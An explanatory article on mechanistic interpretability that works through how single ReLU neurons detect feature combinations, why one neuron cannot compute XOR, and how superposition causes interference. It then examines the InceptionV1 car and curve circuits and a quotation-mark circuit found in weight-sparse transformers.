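# Single ReLU neurons as detectors of feature combinations

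## What one ReLU neuron can and cannot detect

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes a list of numbers as input, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed function to the sum. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) neuron, that function is max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The neuron's output is therefore either zero (inactive) or positive (active), and its weights and bias determine which inputs activate it.

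Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain networks from the inside, study what single neurons detect because training sets the weights and nobody writes down what they mean. Suppose a neuron fires when a text is in French and mentions a dog, and stays at zero otherwise. Its weights then have a plain description that anyone can check by arithmetic, and the neuron is a small circuit that takes two properties as input and outputs their combination. A single neuron can detect some combinations very well but cannot detect others whatever its weights, and the algebra for both cases is short enough to do in full.

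### The neuron inside its layer

The neurons in question sit in MLP layers (the letters stand for multilayer perceptron, an old name for a stack of such layers). In a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, an MLP layer works on one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The network keeps a running vector at each token position, the residual stream, and every layer reads from that vector and adds something to it. For a neuron with input vector x,

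a = ReLU(w · x + b).

Here w holds the input weights, b is the bias, and the dot product w · x multiplies matching entries and adds the results. The quantity inside the brackets is the pre-activation, and a is the activation. The neuron also has a second vector, its output weights u, and it contributes a times u to what the layer passes on. So the input weights decide what the neuron responds to and the output weights decide what it causes, and it is quite possible to know one without the other. (Many current language models use gated neurons instead, which multiply two weighted sums, one of them passed through a nonlinearity.)

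The inputs with w · x + b = 0 form a flat boundary, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. The neuron outputs zero on one side of the boundary, and on the other side its activation grows in proportion to the distance from it. Most of a single neuron's limits come from having only one flat boundary.

The entries of x usually mean little one by one, so it helps to rewrite the input in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "the text is in French", and its feature direction is the vector that the network adds to the layer's activations when the property is present. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, follow earlier work in supposing that a layer's activations are simply the sum of these vectors. With f_i for the value of feature i and d_i for its direction,

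x = Σ f_i d_i, and so w · x + b = Σ f_i (w · d_i) + b.

Everything that follows relies mostly on the second equation, which replaces a long row of raw weights with one number per feature, w · d_i, the neuron's response to that feature. If the weights point along a feature's direction, the response is positive and the feature pushes the neuron towards firing. If they are at a right angle to it, the feature has no effect, and if they point the opposite way, the feature pushes the neuron away from firing.

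The hypothesis that the input is such a sum is called the linear representation hypothesis. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, states it as an approximation and allows for a residual, the part of the vector that the listed features do not account for. A real neuron's pre-activation therefore also includes the dot product of w with the residual, which no listed feature explains.

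### Logic from weights and a bias

In the simplest setting, each feature has its own coordinate and is either absent (0) or present (1), so the entries x1 and x2 are the feature values. With both weights at 1 and a bias of −1, the neuron computes AND, because the pre-activation is exactly zero when only one feature is present and positive only when both are. Other choices of the two weights and the bias give other gates.

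| x1 | x2 | Both: ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) | Either: ReLU(x1 + x2) | First without second: ReLU(x1 − x2) | Neither: ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The bias works as an entry requirement. With n features at weight 1 each and a bias of −(k − 1), the neuron fires when at least k of the n are present. "Either" is the case k = 1, and "both" is the case k = n = 2. For four features and k = 3 the bias is −2:

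| Features present, out of four | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

As the last column shows, a ReLU neuron's output keeps increasing with each feature beyond the required number. A neuron that detects "at least three" therefore outputs 1 or 2, depending on how many features are present. If a later layer requires a yes-or-no input, it has to correct for this difference.

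A negative weight lets a neuron detect a combination of features only when another feature is absent. For example, ReLU(x1 + x2 − x3 − 1) fires only when the first two features are present and the third is absent. The negative weight must be large enough to offset the highest pre-activation the other features can produce. In the three-of-four detector, the pre-activation reaches 2 when all four features are present. The neuron would still fire in that case if a forbidden feature had a weight of −1, so the weight must be −2 or lower.

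These constructions already appear in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943), which describes the brain's nerve cells in the notation of symbolic logic. McCulloch and Pitts assumed that a cell either fires or does not, that a fixed number of its synapses must be excited to make it fire, and that any active inhibitory synapse prevents it from firing. The firing of a cell then corresponds to a proposition, and they drew small nets for "or", "and", and "this and not that". They also noted that for any assignment of true and false to the neurons of a net, except all false, a single neuron can be built that fires only for that assignment.

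The ReLU version of that last construction has weight 1 on each of the p features that must be present, weight −1 on each feature that must be absent, and a bias of −(p − 1). The pre-activation is 1 on the intended pattern and zero or below if any required feature is missing or any forbidden one is present. A ReLU neuron can also cover the exception, since a positive bias makes it fire when no features are present, as in the "neither" column above. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2024) trace neural networks back to this 1943 neuron but add that their modern use in language processing no longer draws on the biology. The logic has carried over better, with the large difference that a ReLU neuron outputs an amount rather than a binary value, and its inputs are usually amounts too.

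### When one strong feature passes for two

If features can be present weakly or strongly, one strong feature can activate the "both" neuron on its own. With x1 = 3 and x2 = 0, the activation is ReLU(3 + 0 − 1) = 2, twice what it is when both features are present at strength 1. This happens because the activation depends only on the sum of the inputs, not on how much each feature contributes.

Making the bias more negative does not solve the problem. A bias of −3 silences the neuron at (3, 0), but the pre-activation for a true pair at (1, 1) is then 2 − 3 = −1, so the neuron misses the pair. Changing the weights does not help either. The point (1, 1) is the average of (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 3). Because the pre-activation is a weighted sum plus a constant, its value at (1, 1) is the average of its values at those three points. If the neuron is silent at all three, none of those values is positive,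 so their average is not positive and the neuron is also silent at (1, 1). Detecting weak pairs while ignoring strong single features therefore requires more than one neuron.

Thresholding the inputs first can prevent one strong feature from triggering a neuron meant to detect two features together. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) describes a way to do this with two ReLU layers, first computing y = ReLU(x − 1/4) and then 1 − ReLU(1 − 2y). The paper presents this as a cut at 1/2, but the formulas return 0 for inputs up to 1/4, 1 for inputs of 3/4 or more, and a linear ramp in between. The method therefore works as long as inputs stay out of the range between 1/4 and 3/4. A feature at strength 3 becomes 1, so an ordinary "both" neuron applied afterwards correctly outputs 0 for (3, 0).

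Trained networks may use a less reliable detector. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, trained small networks on logical formulas and found neurons of the form ReLU(x1 + x2 − b), where b is suited to the size of the inputs. They call this soft Boolean logic. It works when the two inputs have known, similar ranges, but it has the weakness described above when one input can grow much larger than the other.

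### When a third feature resembles the pair

The second problem arises even when features are strictly present or absent. So far each feature had its own coordinate. Suppose instead that the directions are general vectors of length 1, with d1 and d2 at a right angle. With w = d1 + d2 and b = −1, we get the "both" neuron again, because w · d1 = w · d2 = 1. The neuron isn't meant to respond to a third feature, but if that feature's direction d3 has a cosine of 0.4 with both d1 and d2, then w · d3 = 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8.

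| Features present | Pre-activation | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| first only | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 |
| third only | 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 | 0 |
| first and second | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 |
| first and third | 1.8 − 1 = 0.8 | 0.8 |
| first, second and third | 2.8 − 1 = 1.8 | 1.8 |

The first and third features together produce a false output of 0.8, close to the 1 that a true pair produces. Hänni and colleagues call such unwanted contributions interference terms, and Shi and colleagues call them cross-talk in their survey. Interference can also lower the output for a true pair. A feature with a cosine of −0.4 to each of the two directions would subtract 0.8 and leave only 0.2.

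Lowering the bias to −1.8 helps here, because the false pair's output falls to exactly zero while the true pair's stays at 0.2. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which studied very small networks that represent many features in few dimensions, gives roughly this as one reason a negative bias matters, since it lets the model discard small amounts of noise. Output weights five times larger can then bring the 0.2 back up to 1. But they also multiply everything else that gets through by five, and with all three features present the result is now 5 instead of 1.

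Adjusting the weights could also remove the response to the third feature. The third direction has a part at right angles to both d1 and d2, and subtracting about 0.97 of a unit vector along that part from w reduces the response to the third feature to zero while the other two responses stay at 1. This always works if the directions are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. When there are more features than dimensions, the directions cannot all be independent, so the responses can no longer all be set separately, and removing one overlap tends to create another.

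The largest overlap between two feature directions also has a lower bound. For N directions of length 1 in m dimensions, Shi and colleagues give the classical bound as √((N − m) / (m(N − 1))), which is about 0.095 for 1,000 features in 100 dimensions. A single overlap of this size does little harm. But ten such features present at once, each with that overlap to both d1 and d2 and all with the same sign, would add 1.9 to the pre-activation of the "both" neuron and activate it with neither of its own features present. In practice the signs differ and partly cancel, and only a few features may be present at a time, so the effect on a neuron depends on which features tend to occur together and cannot be determined from the weights alone.

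### "Exactly one of two"

Better-separated features and cleaner inputs would cure both of the troubles so far. They do nothing for "exactly one of two", the function that logicians call exclusive or, XOR for short. Let w1 and w2 be the neuron's responses to the two features. The neuron would have to satisfy four conditions:

1. Neither feature present, so silent: b ≤ 0.
2. Only the first, so active: w1 + b > 0.
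3. Only the second, so active: w2 + b > 0.
4. Both, so silent: w1 + w2 + b ≤ 0.

Adding the second and third conditions gives w1 + w2 + 2b > 0, or w1 + w2 + b > −b. By the first condition, −b is at least zero, so w1 + w2 + b is greater than zero. This violates the fourth condition, so no choice of weights and bias works. *The XOR Problem*, a chapter from a university course, makes the same argument for a neuron with an all-or-none output, so the limitation comes from the weighted sum rather than the ReLU. Geometrically, a flat boundary would have to separate "neither" and "both" from "only the first" and "only the second". These two pairs have the same midpoint, which would have to lie on both sides of the boundary.

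Two neurons are enough. One solution takes the detector for "first without second", ReLU(x1 − x2), and its mirror image ReLU(x2 − x1), and adds their activations. Another takes "either" and "both" and lets the output weights do the rest:

| x1 | x2 | Either: ReLU(x1 + x2) | Both: ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) | Either − 2 × Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
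| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In the second solution, neither neuron detects "exactly one", even partially. A researcher who studied them separately could describe both correctly and still overlook what the layer computes, because the function appears only in the sum of their outputs, weighted by 1 and −2. Even in this noiseless network with two inputs, a single neuron is too small a unit of analysis.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved the single-layer limit, among several others, in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. According to the course chapter *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, this correct theorem about one-layer networks led many people to believe, wrongly, that no neural network could compute XOR.

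### Reading the weights

All of these calculations started from known feature directions. In a trained network the directions aren't given, and without them the weights can be misleading. For example, suppose two features in a two-dimensional layer have directions (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). These are at right angles, so the features do not interfere. The "both" neuron for them has input weights d1 + d2, which is (0, 1.41). Someone who saw only these weights would conclude that the neuron ignores the first coordinate and reads a single feature from the second, when it actually detects a pair of features.

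*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that set out the programme of reading circuits from weights, says that individual weights become meaningful once one understands the features they connect. In the image classifier it describes, many of the earlier neurons matched one recognisable feature, so a weight from such a neuron was a weight from that feature. But one neuron responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When the researchers generated images to excite it as strongly as possible, they got eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so the neuron was not responding to some subtle property that all three share. A neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated features is called polysemantic, and one that responds to a single recognisable feature is called monosemantic. Weights between polysemantic neurons are harder to interpret. If a neuron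 with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 possible connections.

The "at least k of n" construction can produce polysemantic neurons. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit trained a network with 16 inputs and 16 hidden neurons to recognise whether any of eight target pairs of inputs was present. One neuron responded to four of the target pairs, with positive weights on their eight inputs and a negative bias. To the extent that the eight weights are equal, such a neuron fires on any two of the eight inputs, but only four of the 28 possible pairs are targets. The neuron's activation was similar for a target pair and for a wrong pair made of one input from each of two target pairs, so the network needed its other neurons to distinguish them.

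The usual explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents or computes more features than it has dimensions or neurons by letting features share them. Shi and colleagues give the smallest possible example, two features in a single dimension with directions +1 and −1, so the layer holds only h = f1 − f2. A neuron that computes ReLU(h) recovers the first feature, and one that computes ReLU(−h) recovers the second. Both are right when at most one feature is present. When both are present, h is zero, the same as when neither is, and both neurons output zero. If each feature appears independently on one input in a hundred, both appear together on one in ten thousand, which may be an acceptable error rate in exchange for the saved dimension. But superposition can erase the information needed to detect a combination of features, and in this example no neuron of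 any kind that reads the layer could detect the pair.

But a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. In the example with the slanted directions, each coordinate responds to both features because the features don't line up with the coordinates, yet there are as many dimensions as features and nothing overlaps. The network with 16 hidden neurons had twice as many neurons as pairs to find, enough for each pair to have its own. Adler and colleagues suspect that training misses this solution because messier ones are so much more numerous, but they say that this still needs proof. With one neuron per pair, 1,000 features would require 499,500 neurons, and Hänni and colleagues show that far fewer can compute all the pairs if the neurons are shared.

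### Tools for finding features and testing neurons

If neurons and features do not match one to one, researchers need another way to find the feature directions. They can train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to reconstruct a layer's activations using a few active units from a large dictionary, in the hope that each unit stands for one feature. A transcoder also uses a few active units from a large dictionary, but it is trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input, so it approximates the layer's computation and doesn't only represent its activations. The units in a standard sparse autoencoder with ReLU have the same form as the neurons above, a weighted sum plus a bias followed by the ReLU, so each is limited to the same flat cut. However, there are many more of them, and training pushes most of them to be inactive on any given input.

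Knowing what a neuron responds to doesn't show whether the network uses that information. Shi and colleagues distinguish these claims, since a feature's value can be readable from a layer even if nothing later in the network depends on it. Testing for use requires an intervention. The simplest is ablation, in which the researcher sets a neuron or a weight to zero, or to its average value, and looks at what changes. The choice of value matters for a neuron that is active most of the time, because later layers may rely on its usual level, which would make zero an unusual input for them.

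A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token, so measuring the change means comparing two whole distributions. This is usually done with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For an original distribution p and a changed distribution q, it is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all tokens, and it is zero only if the two are identical. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and after an ablation it gives each of them 0.5. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(1.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.2), or about 0.37. With the two distributions swapped, it is about 0.51, so a reported figure means little unless the reader knows which distribution came first.

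## A car detector in an image classifier

InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, has a neuron that detects cars in mixed4c, one of its middle-to-late layers. The network sorts photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. *Zoom In*, by Olah and colleagues at OpenAI, presents the car detector as one of three worked examples of circuits. The neuron has positive weights from neurons in the previous layer that respond to windows, car bodies and wheels. Windows increase its activation when they are at the top of the area it covers, and wheels when they are at the bottom.

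### How weights encode a part in a place

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network. Each layer has a grid of positions corresponding to places in the image, and each neuron has one activation at every position. A neuron applies the same weights at every position, so the car neuron can detect a car anywhere in the image.

At each position the neuron reads a small neighbourhood of the previous layer. It therefore needs a whole grid of weights for each input neuron, for example five by five. Write W_c(s) for the weight on input neuron c at offset s from the centre, and a_c(p + s) for that neuron's activation there. The pre-activation at position p is then

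z(p) = b + Σ_c Σ_s W_c(s) a_c(p + s).

This is the ordinary weighted sum with more terms. A wheel at the lower left and a wheel at the upper left now have separate weights, so they are two different features for the neuron.

A made-up three-by-three version shows the effect. The window neuron has a weight of 1 in each top cell and −1 in each bottom cell, the wheel neuron has the reverse, and the body neuron has a weight of 1 in the centre. All other weights are zero, the bias is −2, and every part that is present has an activation of 1.

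| Parts in the neighbourhood | Weighted sum | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Car: one window on top, body in the centre, two wheels below | 4 | 2 |
| The same car upside down | −2 | 0 |
| Two wheels below, nothing else | 2 | 0 |
| Three windows on top, nothing else | 3 | 1 |

The upside-down car has the same parts as the upright one and doesn't activate the detector only because they are in the wrong places. The last row is a mistake, since a row of windows on a building would activate this car detector. A bias of −3 would prevent this and still give an output of 1 for the upright car, but stronger window activations would make the detector fire on the building again. The weights of the real car neuron show which parts in which places push it towards firing. Whether it fires only when all the parts are present also depends on its bias and on how strongly the part neurons usually fire.

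The weight grids in the essay are also slightly simplified. For many of the neurons it discusses, a first set of weights compresses the previous layer's activations at each position into fewer units, these go through a ReLU, and a larger grid of weights is applied to the result. Olah and colleagues multiplied the two sets of weights together and left out the ReLU in between. Where that ReLU outputs zero, the combined grid shows an influence that the network does not pass on.

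### Why the inputs were readable

The researchers could read the car neuron's weights directly because they had already worked out what its input neurons respond to. Each number in the wheel neuron's grid was therefore the car neuron's response to a wheel in one position.

Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a talk on the same work, compared the task to reading a program whose variables have lost their definitions. Only the first layer is readable from the start, because its weights multiply pixels, whose meaning is already known. Olah said his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", with coverage of about 80% in the early layers. The car circuit comes from the part of the network that the team could read, so it is weak evidence of how readable the rest is.

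The reading also depends on the neurons being named correctly. Olah's example was a neuron that fires for photographs of dogs. From the photographs alone, it could be a detector for dog heads, for snouts, or for a kind of fur found only on heads. To narrow this down, the team used feature visualisation, which adjusts the pixels of an image step by step to make a neuron fire as strongly as possible. The resulting image contained a snout, eyes and fur arranged roughly as they are on a head, which supports the interpretation that the neuron detects dog heads. But one image per neuron is weak evidence for a name when the interpretation of every later weight depends on it. The team tested the method much more rigorously on a simpler family of neurons.

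### Testing the method on curves

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, studied ten neurons in the early layer mixed3b that respond to curved lines, each at its own orientation. They expected the work to take a week, but it took months. These neurons were suitable to study because curves are easy to draw to specification and only a few layers separate the neurons from the pixels.

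Most of the detailed statistics are about neuron 379. It fires in 11% of cases across the dataset, and its average pre-activation is about −200, so it usually isn't close to firing. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, images with no curve, and images with a curve more than 45 degrees off the neuron's preferred orientation. When the neuron fired strongly, the image had nearly always been sorted as a curve or an imperfect curve.

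When the neuron fires, however, it usually fires weakly, and strong firing is very rare. To decide how much the weak cases matter, the researchers weighted each activation level by its frequency, so an activation of 10 in one image out of a hundred counts as much as an activation of 1 in ten. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the neuron's output.

That leaves 45% for images in which Cammarata had seen no suitable curve. Cammarata and colleagues attributed this to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. Because the pre-activation is a plain sum, multiplying each input by its weight gives that input's exact contribution, and a picture built from these contributions often revealed a faint curve that the labelling had missed. The researchers did not quantify how much of the 45% these faint curves explain. Many of the images that excite the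 neuron most are clocks, and the same technique shows that it is responding to the clock's curve rather than to the clock as a whole. The researchers also found that most images labelled as curves lay in the range where the neuron fired weakly or not at all, which they attributed at least partly to labelling errors and the rarity of curves. There is therefore much better evidence that strong firing indicates a curve than that the neuron fires strongly whenever a curve is present.

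Drawn curves allowed a more direct test because the researchers could vary orientation and radius separately. The best drawings raised activations up to 24 standard deviations above the dataset average. The neurons responded to a wide range of radii, and colour and filling made little difference. Sharp angles activated them less, and the response grew as the researchers rounded the angle into an arc, so orientation alone did not explain the response. However, barely visible changes to a drawing could move the activation by several standard deviations.

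The researchers also took photographs that excited one curve neuron and rotated them. The plot of a neuron's activation against the angle, called a tuning curve, was bell-shaped around the neuron's preferred orientation, and as one neuron stopped firing, the next one started. *Zoom In* says that the family of curve neurons covers the full circle, but the measurements show two large gaps in one part of the circle and smaller ones opposite. "Double curve" neurons, which each respond to curves at two very different orientations, partly explain the gaps.

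### Curve neurons rebuilt by hand

The curve neurons get their inputs mainly from simpler curve and line detectors in the layer before. For an earlier curve detector with a similar orientation, the positive weights in the five-by-five grid form a curve, surrounded by small negative or zero weights. The neuron thus adds up evidence for a short piece of curve at each point along a longer one. Earlier detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path. The pattern of weights rotates with the neuron's orientation, so anyone who understands one of the ten circuits largely understands the others.

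If this account is right, we should be able to build a curve detector from it without copying the trained weights. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) does this with a small Python program that sets the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, around 50,000 parameters in all. The paper finds that, on drawn curves, the artificial neurons approximate the trained ones across a range of radii and orientations.

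This is strong evidence that the algorithm the team described is enough to detect curves, but weaker evidence that the trained neurons do nothing else. The copy did not match the natural neurons' tolerance of different colours and textures, which *Curve Detectors* had claimed as one of their properties. Olah and colleagues also acknowledged that they did not understand the role of many smaller weights in the trained circuit.

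The team had to edit the network to show that the classifier relies on a neuron, because drawn curves and a rebuilt circuit can't show this. InceptionV1 handles left-facing and right-facing dog heads in two mirrored pathways that inhibit each other, and later neurons respond to either. The neurons for a head with a neck use the same spatial coding as the car neuron, and a head excites them only on the correct side. Olah reported in his talk that when the team removed the detector for right-facing heads with necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right. The explanation of the circuit predicts this failure, so the result supports it.

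### The car feature one layer later

The car neuron did well on these tests, since it had a recognisable meaning and its inputs made sense. Olah and colleagues found that the network then spreads the car feature over several neurons in the next layer that seem mainly to detect dogs, rather than keeping a dedicated car neuron or building a better one.

Two imaginary neurons show how later layers could still use the information. The first outputs 1 for a left-facing dog and the second outputs 1 for a right-facing dog. A car adds 1 to both.

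| In the image | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Left-facing dog | 1 | 0 |
| Right-facing dog | 0 | 1 |
| Car | 1 | 1 |
| Left-facing dog and car | 2 | 1 |

A later neuron that computes ReLU(n1 + n2 − 1) fires for the car but not for either dog alone. Another that computes ReLU(n1 − n2) fires for the left-facing dog but not for the car. The two neurons n1 and n2 therefore represent three features, with "car" represented by the direction (1, 1) rather than by either neuron alone.

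The drawback is ambiguity when objects appear together. Two dogs facing opposite ways give (1, 1), the same as a car. If activations vary in strength, (2, 1) could be a left-facing dog next to a car, or two dogs facing opposite ways, with the left-facing one producing the stronger activation.

Olah and colleagues explained the spreading as a way to save neurons. As long as cars and dogs do not occur together, a later layer can recover the dog feature accurately, so the network can store the car feature in dog neurons, freeing a neuron for another feature. They called this superposition. InceptionV1 has many dog neurons that can hold the car feature, because classifying ImageNet images requires distinguishing about a hundred kinds of dog.

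Dogs do sit in cars and walk past them, so the argument holds only if the overlap is rare or does little harm. The essay presents the saving of neurons as its authors' belief, and doesn't measure how often the overlap occurs or how much accuracy the network would lose without the extra neurons. The observation behind that belief is firmer. The network had a clean car neuron before it mixed cars with dogs, which is why Olah and colleagues called the mixed neurons "in some sense, deliberate". If it had never separated the two, a neuron that responds to both could simply be the result of poor detection.

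This complicates explaining a network neuron by neuron. The car feature has its own neuron in mixed4c but not in the next layer. Someone who labeled each of those later neurons by its main function would write "dog" several times and miss the car feature, even though the network still represents it.

### What the 2020 essay claimed

*Zoom In* makes three central claims about features, though it is sometimes remembered as a case for single neurons. The first is that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and correspond to directions, meaning weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can study and understand. The third, universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

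The essay's first claim refers to individual neurons for convenience, because they are often the most helpful unit to discuss, though other combinations sometimes work better. Drawing on thousands of hours of study, the essay concludes that a typical neuron, "or in some cases" another direction, is understandable. It does not claim this of every neuron, and it calls polysemantic neurons a major challenge for its research programme. It also labels all three of its claims speculative and compares them to the three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the last of which was badly wrong.

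Universality had the least support at the time. The team had seen curve detectors in several other image networks, including some trained on a different dataset, but called this evidence anecdotal. Some later work supports the claim. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports a similar circuit in an image transformer, which has a very different design. In that circuit, line detectors combine into a curve detector and then into a more complex one. The units are learned features rather than neurons, so the result supports universality only for circuits of features.

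In his talk, Olah also asked whether there were hidden features that nobody sees because they are always small parts of many neurons. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, found some among the curve detectors, the family that the team had studied most closely. She trained sparse autoencoders on the early layers and found curve features that matched the known neurons, as well as others that filled several of the gaps between them. One double-curve neuron split mainly into two ordinary curve features and a remaining double one. When Gorton trained autoencoders with a stronger penalty on activity, the double feature shrank and the two single ones grew, which suggests that the double feature was partly an artefact of the method. She presented these as early examples and did not try to measure systematically how common they are.

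Filling the gaps in the curve family may still not give the right units. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders still split the family into separate units for different ranges of orientation. The paper instead uses blocks, which are groups of dimensions that act as one unit, and a single block covered curves at every orientation. On this view, the ten neurons are rough samples of one continuous quantity, the angle of a curve. This would count against treating single neurons as the units, and also against the 2020 idea that a feature is a single direction.

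## Quotation-mark neurons in a transformer with few weights

The researchers could interpret the car neuron because they had already worked out what its inputs meant. This is much harder in an ordinary language model, where each neuron connects to thousands of others, most of which have no clear meaning. Another option is to train a network whose neurons have only a few connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with small transformers trained on Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). One of their models closes a string with the correct quotation mark, and they traced this ability to two neurons and one attention head, joined by nine weights.

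### Training with most weights at zero

The models follow the design of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The main difference is that after every training step, the program keeps only the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. At the start of training, every weight can be nonzero, and the number allowed shrinks gradually, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remains. A milder rule sets three quarters of the activations to zero at each stage.

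In an ordinary model, a feature direction usually has many nonzero entries, so a neuron's response to one feature is a sum over many weights. A neuron in a weight-sparse model reads only a few entries of the residual stream, called channels, which makes training more likely to give a feature its own channel. The neuron's response to that feature then depends on a single weight, as in the simple gates with inputs x1 and x2. Leo Gao argues in *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that the method also rules out interference weights, which exist only because features overlap. This seems a little optimistic, because the paper reports that some concepts, especially in harder tasks, stay spread across several neurons and channels that also have other uses.

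The neurons use GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU that multiplies the pre-activation z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The output is 2.996 at z = 3 and −0.004 at z = −3, and it falls as low as about −0.17 in between. Unlike a ReLU neuron, a GELU neuron does not output exactly zero for negative pre-activations, but the account of thresholds and weighted sums still applies.

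### How the model closes a string

Python accepts single or double quotation marks around a string, as long as both ends match. The test gives the model a string that opens with `("` or `('`, and the model must predict either `")` or `')`. Each two-character sequence is a single token, so the model can distinguish an opening mark from a closing one.

The opening token puts its type on two channels of the residual stream, 207 for double quotes and 205 for single ones. In the first MLP layer, neuron 863 reads channel 207 and detects double quotes, while neuron 2790 reads channel 205 and detects single quotes. Within the circuit, each neuron has just one input weight. Both then write to two further channels, 985 and 460. (The paper's text calls these channels neurons, but they are places in the residual stream where the outputs of the two neurons add up.) With every activation set to 1 and every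 output weight to 1 or −1, the arithmetic looks like this:

| Token | Neuron 863 | Neuron 2790 | Channel 985: sum | Channel 460: difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `("` | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| `('` | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| any other | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Channel 985 therefore shows that a string has opened, and channel 460 shows which kind of mark opened it. As with "exactly one of two", the useful quantities appear only when the two neurons' outputs are combined. Sums and differences are linear, so the later layer could have computed them directly from channels 205 and 207. The neurons presumably help because their threshold removes weak or negative values that other tokens leave on those channels.

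An attention head then carries this information from the opening mark to the end of the string. It compares a number computed at the current token (the query) with a number at each earlier token (the key), turns the results into proportions that add up to 1, and uses these to take a weighted average of a third number (the value) from those tokens. Queries, keys and values are generally vectors, but this circuit needs only one entry of each. The key comes from channel 985, the value comes from channel 460, and the query is roughly constant.

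Suppose the opening mark gets a score of 6 and each of 20 other tokens gets 0. The head takes e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives the opening mark 403/423, or about 95% of the attention. If the value is 1 for a double quote, −1 for a single quote and 0 for the other tokens, the head outputs 0.95 for a double quote and −0.95 for a single quote. With 200 other tokens the output shrinks to 0.67 or −0.67, which still has the right sign. The head writes its result to channel 83, and the model predicts the closing mark from that channel.

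This accounts for all nine weights. Two lead into the neurons, four lead out of them, two carry the channels to the key and the value, and one writes the result. Treating the query as constant is an approximation, which Gao and colleagues checked on ordinary training text. Fixing the query raised the model's loss by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 for setting it to zero. They call the first increase small, but it is nearly a fifth of the second, so the query does seem to vary usefully somewhere outside this task.

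### Testing the circuit by removing the rest

To find the circuit, Gao and colleagues pruned the model. They fixed as many neurons and channels as possible at their average activation over the training data, while keeping the task loss at or below a target, usually 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct token. They repeated this for 20 small Python tasks. The sparse models' circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those of ordinary dense models that predicted text about equally well. When the researchers instead removed only a task's circuit, performance on that task collapsed.

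The quotation-mark circuit is one of the cleanest results. Its two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses nine of them. A simplified version of the circuit that counts nested brackets uses six channels with 283 connections, and it leaves out other components with another 1,217. Gao and colleagues examined only three circuits by hand, which they chose because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

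A small circuit that performs a task may not be the one the full model uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the finding of smaller circuits for most tasks in models trained on simple English stories, then tested the pruning method on a nonsense task in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes (neurons or channels) with over 95% accuracy, although the model had no reason to have learned this rule. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" took about ten nodes.

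Drori also pruned a model 100 times on sentences with two names of opposite gender, where the pronoun had to match the first name. Choosing the pronoun opposite to the second name's gender also gives the right answer on these sentences. Many of the pruned circuits used this shortcut and failed when both names had the same gender. The full model gave the correct pronoun about 81% of the time on same-gender sentences, so it cannot have relied on the shortcut.

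Drori says these results count against the pruning method but leave open whether sparse training makes models readable. They are also only indirect evidence about the quotation-mark circuit, because Drori mostly set removed activations to zero, while OpenAI used averages, which Drori suspects would have been more faithful. Gao and colleagues also tested their descriptions by changing individual activations by hand, and they examined channel 83 on all kinds of Python text. The channel was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere, although they say they picked it because it was unusually clean.

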